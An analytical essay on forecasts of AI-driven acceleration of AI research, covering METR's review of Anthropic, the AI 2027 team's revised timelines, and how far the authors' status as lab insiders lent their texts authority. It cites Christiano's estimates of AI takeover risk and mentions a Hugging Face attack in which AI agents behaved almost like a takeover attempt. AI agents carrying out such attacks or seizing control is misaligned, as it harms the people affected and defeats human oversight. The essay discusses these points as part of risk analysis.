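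Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

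METR's own view had changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key areas. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, still considered the risk from Anthropic's July models low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

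### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If growth on the index is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speedup is 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7. They judged that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each researcher's output, because much of the progress comes from computing power. If half does, as in the original timelines model, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to run 1.7 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). In the story, software research runs at 1.9 times the normal speed by the end of 2026.

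The team's own model had missed badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large a speedup by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but found no firm answer. They then forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A lab with a SAR would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the SAR with the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, would exist by the end of 2027.

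They tried several methods:

| Method | When it predicts a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
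| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that a software-driven explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from one company, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last method is the most questionable. Its February date comes from the small fraction of runs that matched METR's estimate, and the model that produced them had just failed for reasons its makers couldn't identify. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

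The forecast also assumes that the overall acceleration is roughly 1.7. With METR's 80% share, an acceleration of 1.3 would mean a speedup from AI of only 1.24-fold, and an acceleration of 3 would mean 2.6-fold. The 1.4 that METR found for all developers' models would mean about 1.3-fold. When a result is very unlikely under a model and the measurement is this uncertain, it is sensible to doubt both the measurement and the model.

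Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Suppose he had thought in August that there was a 15% chance of one before 2028. To raise that to 50%, he would need evidence about six times as likely to appear if a SAR was coming by then as if it wasn't. METR's report is strong evidence that something at Anthropic sped up, but it probably isn't that strong as evidence about the date of full automation. The forecasters say other evidence also influenced them. They used their new dates to call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

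### Slower forecasts, and Christiano's

Some of the doubts predate METR's report. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks in its own index, which would make the jump by its Mythos Preview model look too large. It mentioned that the writer Ramez Naam had tried to convert the model's score to Epoch AI's public scale. It also suggested that the jump might be temporary if it came from training an unusually large model. METR's finding on training compute counts against that explanation, but not against the suspicion about benchmarks. In September, Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement.

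Mowshowitz accepts that skeptics could look at public models alone and see a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in speed, but he thinks the data METR has since published on unreleased models rules that out. He also found it strange that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. But he thinks some people have now overreacted. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

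Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the forecasters more deeply. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 10–20% over the next three years. He still sees too little evidence that better AI researchers could keep progress accelerating for long on a fixed supply of chips. METR's report hardly tests this, because Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period the report covers.

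Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AIs that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research in 2027 was "slightly more likely than not". The two agreed that even Erdil's probabilities were high enough to require a serious plan.

Expert panels have given even later dates. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among forecasters with excellent records was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder to reach than a SAR. The panel also answered half a year before METR's report, and the institute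 has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, is at least as worried as Kokotajlo. He led the company's alignment research and helped invent its method of training chatbots on people's ratings. He later ran AI safety work for the US government and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives his forecasts as a private citizen. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence has about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance over a slightly longer period, but Christiano was forecasting more powerful AI, which people would have very little chance of controlling. His forecast may therefore imply faster progress than theirs.

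Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives his estimate of the risk that a takeover ever happens as about 50% if AI is built as fast and as carelessly as possible. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control.

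He reasons partly from mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. The analogy is weakest for experiments, because a computer can check a formal proof within minutes, while testing a new training method may take weeks of scarce chip time.

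## How much the authority of these texts rested on insider status

Erdil, at Google DeepMind, and Christiano, formerly at OpenAI, disagree widely about how soon AI will overtake people. Working at a frontier lab evidently doesn't determine what a person will forecast, but it does affect how other people present the forecast, and perhaps how far they believe it. The word "insider" can refer to four different advantages:

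1. Unpublished facts, such as how well a lab's next model performs
2. Judgement about research, trained by doing it or watching it closely
3. Acquaintance with the people who run the labs, and with their plans
4. Credibility from having left at a cost

A person can have one kind of inside knowledge without the others. Somebody in a lab's finance department may know next year's computing budget but not which experiments will work.

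### What the authors claimed for themselves

In the note at the front of his essays, Aschenbrenner wrote that he "used to work at OpenAI" but was relying on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". But he opened the introduction with "You can see the future first in San Francisco" and wrote that perhaps "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, had situational awareness. He counted himself among them. He based their authority on their judgement, because they had "trusted the trendlines" and so predicted the recent advances, and on their position, because "they are the ones building this technology".

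Leopold Aschenbrenner personally knew many of the people he wrote about in *Situational Awareness*. He dedicated the essays to Ilya Sutskever and thanked Jan Leike, Sholto Douglas and others for "formative discussions". When he wrote that companies were adding another zero to their "boardroom plans" every six months, he was claiming to know what powerful people intended.

A few pages later, Aschenbrenner wrote that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" for anyone who looks at the trends. He probably meant that the evidence is public but few people take it seriously. If so, belonging to the few hundred adds nothing to the argument, because an outsider with the same graphs can reason equally well. The claim also makes disagreement look like ignorance, even when a reader has studied the same trends and expects slower progress.

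Kokotajlo and colleagues based AI 2027 on "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". They didn't explain what the experience at OpenAI had contributed. Before publication, the AI Futures Project's website had more modestly listed "trend extrapolations, expert opinions, and informed guesses". The published introduction left out "informed guesses" and added the OpenAI experience and the forecasting record, although the supplements still rely on many guesses.

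The team also drew on people who were still inside the labs. In the introduction, it notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. According to the AI Futures Project, researchers from the same three companies had taken part in its tabletop exercises. The team thanks a long list of people for reviewing the text, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Being on the list doesn't imply agreement, since it also includes Gary Marcus, who called AI 2027 a work of fiction.

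Neither author's break with OpenAI plays much part in his arguments. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity became known mainly through journalists. Aschenbrenner has described a similar but smaller sacrifice. According to Dubach, he says he turned down a departure agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which cost him about $1 million in vested equity. OpenAI later promised not to take such equity, so it is unclear whether he lost the money for good, and he hadn't chosen to leave. Refusing to sign is still good evidence that he valued his freedom to speak, but it has no bearing on whether AI can do a researcher's job by 2027.

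### Where inside knowledge entered the arguments

Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 forecast before OpenAI hired him, so the job can't explain its accuracy. Astral Codex Ten implies that the forecast helped him get the job. If labs hire people who already understand where AI is going, former lab staff will forecast better than average even if they learned nothing there.

In 2021, his median forecast for AGI was about 2029. By January 2024, while he still worked at OpenAI, it had moved to 2027. Even if inside knowledge caused the whole change, it brought his forecast forward by only about two years. It probably accounted for much less, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out publicly in that period. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, notes that the release of ChatGPT led many officials and experts to expect AGI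 within years or decades.

The other AI 2027 authors reached similar conclusions without a job at a frontier lab. Lifland's forecast dates differed from the FutureSearch forecasters' by about three years, but they were all outsiders, so inside knowledge can't explain that gap.

Lab staff supplied some of the numbers in the takeoff forecast. The team interviewed staff about research speed and polled friends at the labs about their best colleagues. The answers were only impressions, but outsiders would have struggled to answer these questions at all.

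Aschenbrenner used inside sources in a similar way. His count of OOMs relies on Epoch AI's public estimates, and Delisle checked it a year later without help from a lab. He turned to insiders where public data was lacking. Labs don't publish their gains from better algorithms, so he inferred them from falling prices, and "a knowledgeable friend" estimated the cost of running one of Google's models. On the shortage of training data, he wrote that "industry insiders seem to be very bullish" and that the labs were "rumored" to be making large bets on new methods. On the shortage of computing power for experiments, he cited colleagues and a rumor about Google DeepMind.

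Readers therefore had to trust him most on the questions that determine whether progress continues and whether it accelerates explosively. The parts of his argument that anyone can check show that computing power was growing quickly, which few informed people disputed. A former employee who has seen an unreleased model can also be much surer of a conclusion than his public sources justify.

### How quickly inside knowledge ages

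Aschenbrenner published two months after he left OpenAI. Kokotajlo had been gone a year when AI 2027 came out and more than two and a half years when he revised his dates in November 2026. Neither man was at the company when it released o1. Some of the inside knowledge in the scenario was out of date, since OpenBrain's large lead reflects OpenAI's position in early 2024.

A former employee's knowledge of unpublished facts goes out of date sooner than their judgement about research. If METR is right that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in the year to October 2026, someone who left in October 2025 was about two years behind, by that measure, at the end of that period. Former employees can still get news from friends, but that news is hearsay, and readers are even less able to assess it than the person repeating it.

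In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, working from outside the labs, wrote that better methods and evidence made them feel "somewhat more confident". METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later, and Lifland and colleagues called it the single biggest reason for their move to 2027.

Other outsiders had been unable to see the change. In spring 2026 Todd considered several explanations for a jump in the capabilities of Anthropic's latest model: the company had only caught up with its competitors, it had trained an unusually large model, or AI was making its researchers far more productive. He didn't believe the last of these, but the public data fitted them all. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an experienced outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration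 either.

This is the best evidence that unpublished facts matter, but visiting evaluators supplied those facts. Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI gave him no such access to Anthropic in 2026. Readers can learn less about current AI development from an author's former job than from a visitor's recent access.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz was impatient with the reaction to the report, asking whether people had needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Many did, with some reason, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its earlier evidence had been poor. When METR reviewed the company's risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research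 had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research doubted the company's claims of a fourfold productivity gain, but expected that credible internal measurements would change the minds of even some strong skeptics.

Access therefore counts for more when the person who has it doesn't work for the company, but the public still has to take that person's word. Infobae reports that Anthropic's redactions make readers rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat, conceded that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the labs. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the full report without giving it to competitors.

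### How readers used the label

Writers who introduced Aschenbrenner usually mentioned OpenAI at once. Marketing AI Institute's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Drops Bombshell AGI Predictions*, gave his former job instead of his name. The article also described him as one of a few hundred "AI insiders" with situational awareness, although he had written only "people" and said that most of them, not all, were in San Francisco and the labs. Axios called him "formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team" and described the essays as a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations". On that reading, the essays were valuable because he had access to insiders, though the same article warned that they relied on a lot of speculation.

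Aschenbrenner's status as a former OpenAI employee got him a hearing from people who disagreed with him. In Lawfare, Kannegieter introduced him as an "ex-OpenAI Superalignment employee" and then disputed his assumptions. 5enses' *AI Part 5* (2024), a column in a local magazine, called him a former OpenAI researcher and summarized him as claiming that people in the San Francisco tech bubble understand what is coming while "the rest of us don't have a clue". The column reported this claim to special knowledge more accurately than his forecast, since it said that hundreds of AGIs would automate AI research when he had written hundreds of millions.

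AI 2027 depended less on insider status. Scott Alexander began his announcement with Kokotajlo's 2021 post and only then mentioned OpenAI. Alexander described Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in a RAND competition, and hoped that his own "celebrity" would make people listen to Kokotajlo. Lawfare presented Kokotajlo and Lifland as relying on research, tabletop exercises and "their own forecasting acumen". A year after publication, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) introduced the authors as "five researchers from the AI Futures Project". Antena 3 did identify Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI employee, but by then he was better known for AI 2027 than for his old job, and its headline called him the expert who had frightened the world.

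The two most prominent political cases, Vance's remark and the call for a Manhattan Project, don't show that the insider label gave these texts authority either, since neither mentioned an author or his former employer.

These examples show how a few editors and officials described the authors, but not what made readers believe them. People tend to give more weight to a text when they trust its author, and an experiment could measure that effect here. Researchers could give one group of readers AI 2027 with Kokotajlo's job history, a second group the same text without it, and a third the text with only his forecasting record, then ask each group how likely they thought the events were. Without such a comparison, no one can separate the influence of insider status from that of Alexander's prose, the authors' publicity or the arguments.

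### Shared assumptions and self-selection

Someone who resigns from a company over safety may still share most of its other beliefs. Critics of AI 2027 see OpenAI's outlook in its emphasis on computing power and its picture of one dominant American company. Even the scenario's hopeful ending depends on managers listening to their own safety staff, which is a modest reform compared with asking whether a company should build such systems at all. DeepSeek's success with fewer chips suggests that computing power matters less than the labs have tended to assume.

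It isn't clear that these beliefs came from OpenAI, though. Kokotajlo already expected AGI soon when he joined, and his co-authors had mostly learned about AI elsewhere. Their shared assumptions may come from a wider circle of lab staff and outside researchers and forecasters who read each other's work and talk to each other. That makes the objection harder to answer, since adding authors from the same circle doesn't make the result much more independent. The team has also changed its mind about the remedy, and by 2026 it was recommending an international agreement and a pause, neither of which fits a frontier lab's business plan.

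Selection is a more serious problem when several former employees give the same warning. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them expect AI to take over research within two years. Ten of those 100 resign to write about the subject, as do nine of the other 900. The public then reads 19 authors, ten of whom hold the alarming view, so a belief held by a tenth of the staff appears to be the majority opinion. People who expected AI to disappoint are also less likely to have joined the lab.

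The alarmed employees could be right despite the selection effect, and since 2024 the alarm has spread well beyond those who leave. More than 1,000 people who still worked at frontier companies signed the August 2026 letter about controlling the pace of AI. But signing a policy letter doesn't commit anyone to a particular timeline, and Erdil shows that people with long timelines work at these companies too.

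Former staff knew what the labs were trying to build, an advantage their critics tended to undervalue. AI 2027 assumes that the leading company will concentrate on automating its own research before automating other people's jobs. A reader who knew AI companies only from their chatbots could easily have found this odd in April 2025. It is now publicly stated policy at OpenAI, which aims to have an AI researcher capable of advancing deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Knowing a company's goal helps predict where it will spend its money and which abilities it will try hardest to create, but is much less useful for predicting whether it will succeed. People who have committed their careers to a project also often underestimate how long it will take.

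### Insider and outsider accuracy

Few forecasts allow a direct comparison. These four come closest.

| What they estimated | Current or former lab staff | Outsiders | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in 2025 | Aschenbrenner: over $200 billion | Financial analysts: $120–130 billion | About $216 billion | Aschenbrenner |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | AI 2027: 85% by mid-2025 | Survey participants: 88% by the end of 2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end | Survey participants |
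| AI revenue in 2025 | AI 2027: $18 billion a year for OpenAI | Survey participants: about half the true total for several companies | About $20 billion a year for OpenAI | AI 2027 |
| How much AI speeds up progress, 2026 | Anthropic: at least 1.5 times | Greenblatt: 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times, going by METR's report | Anthropic |

The three-out-of-four result makes the insiders look better than it should. AI 2027 had only one author who had worked at a frontier lab. Anthropic was describing itself in September, a few weeks before the period METR assessed, so its claim was more a measurement than a forecast. Aschenbrenner's success didn't require inside knowledge.

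Anthropic's staff made mistakes about the same subject despite their inside access. In the spring, they reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research was very skeptical and guessed that speeding up human work 40-fold would far more than double progress. By October, staff reported a 12-fold gain, and METR's figures implied that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. If staff exaggerate their own productivity, as METR suspects, the true gain was below 12-fold and Anthropic's estimate was even further off. The outsiders seem to have better understood how productivity affects progress, though the company knew more about its current speed.

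Lab staff can also generalize too readily from their own workplace. According to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of all code by September 2025 would have looked much more accurate if he had limited it to companies like his own.

Expertise in AI alone is not enough either. Professional forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how fast models would improve on the MATH test, and Aschenbrenner notes that the typical machine learning researcher surveyed was even more pessimistic. One researcher had told the test's creators that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. Shortly before Minerva's release, the Google staff who built it would have known that a model could reach 50%, but few of the researchers surveyed could have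 had that information.

Outsiders who followed the trends sometimes forecast AI progress very well. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who later criticized AI 2027's takeoff forecast, that no AI would get an A on Caplan's midterm exam before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Barnett didn't need an inside source to win, and he went on to argue against an intelligence explosion, so predicting the exam result correctly didn't commit him to Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

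None of these results shows who is right about the largest disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put AGI around 2050, and the AI 2027 team expects an automated researcher in 2027, but these are different milestones and neither date has passed. In METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027. If AI meets that condition, comparing the two groups' answers with what happens next would be a fairer test. Eighteen forecasters are too few to settle which kind of expertise is better, and none of them took part as a representative of the labs.
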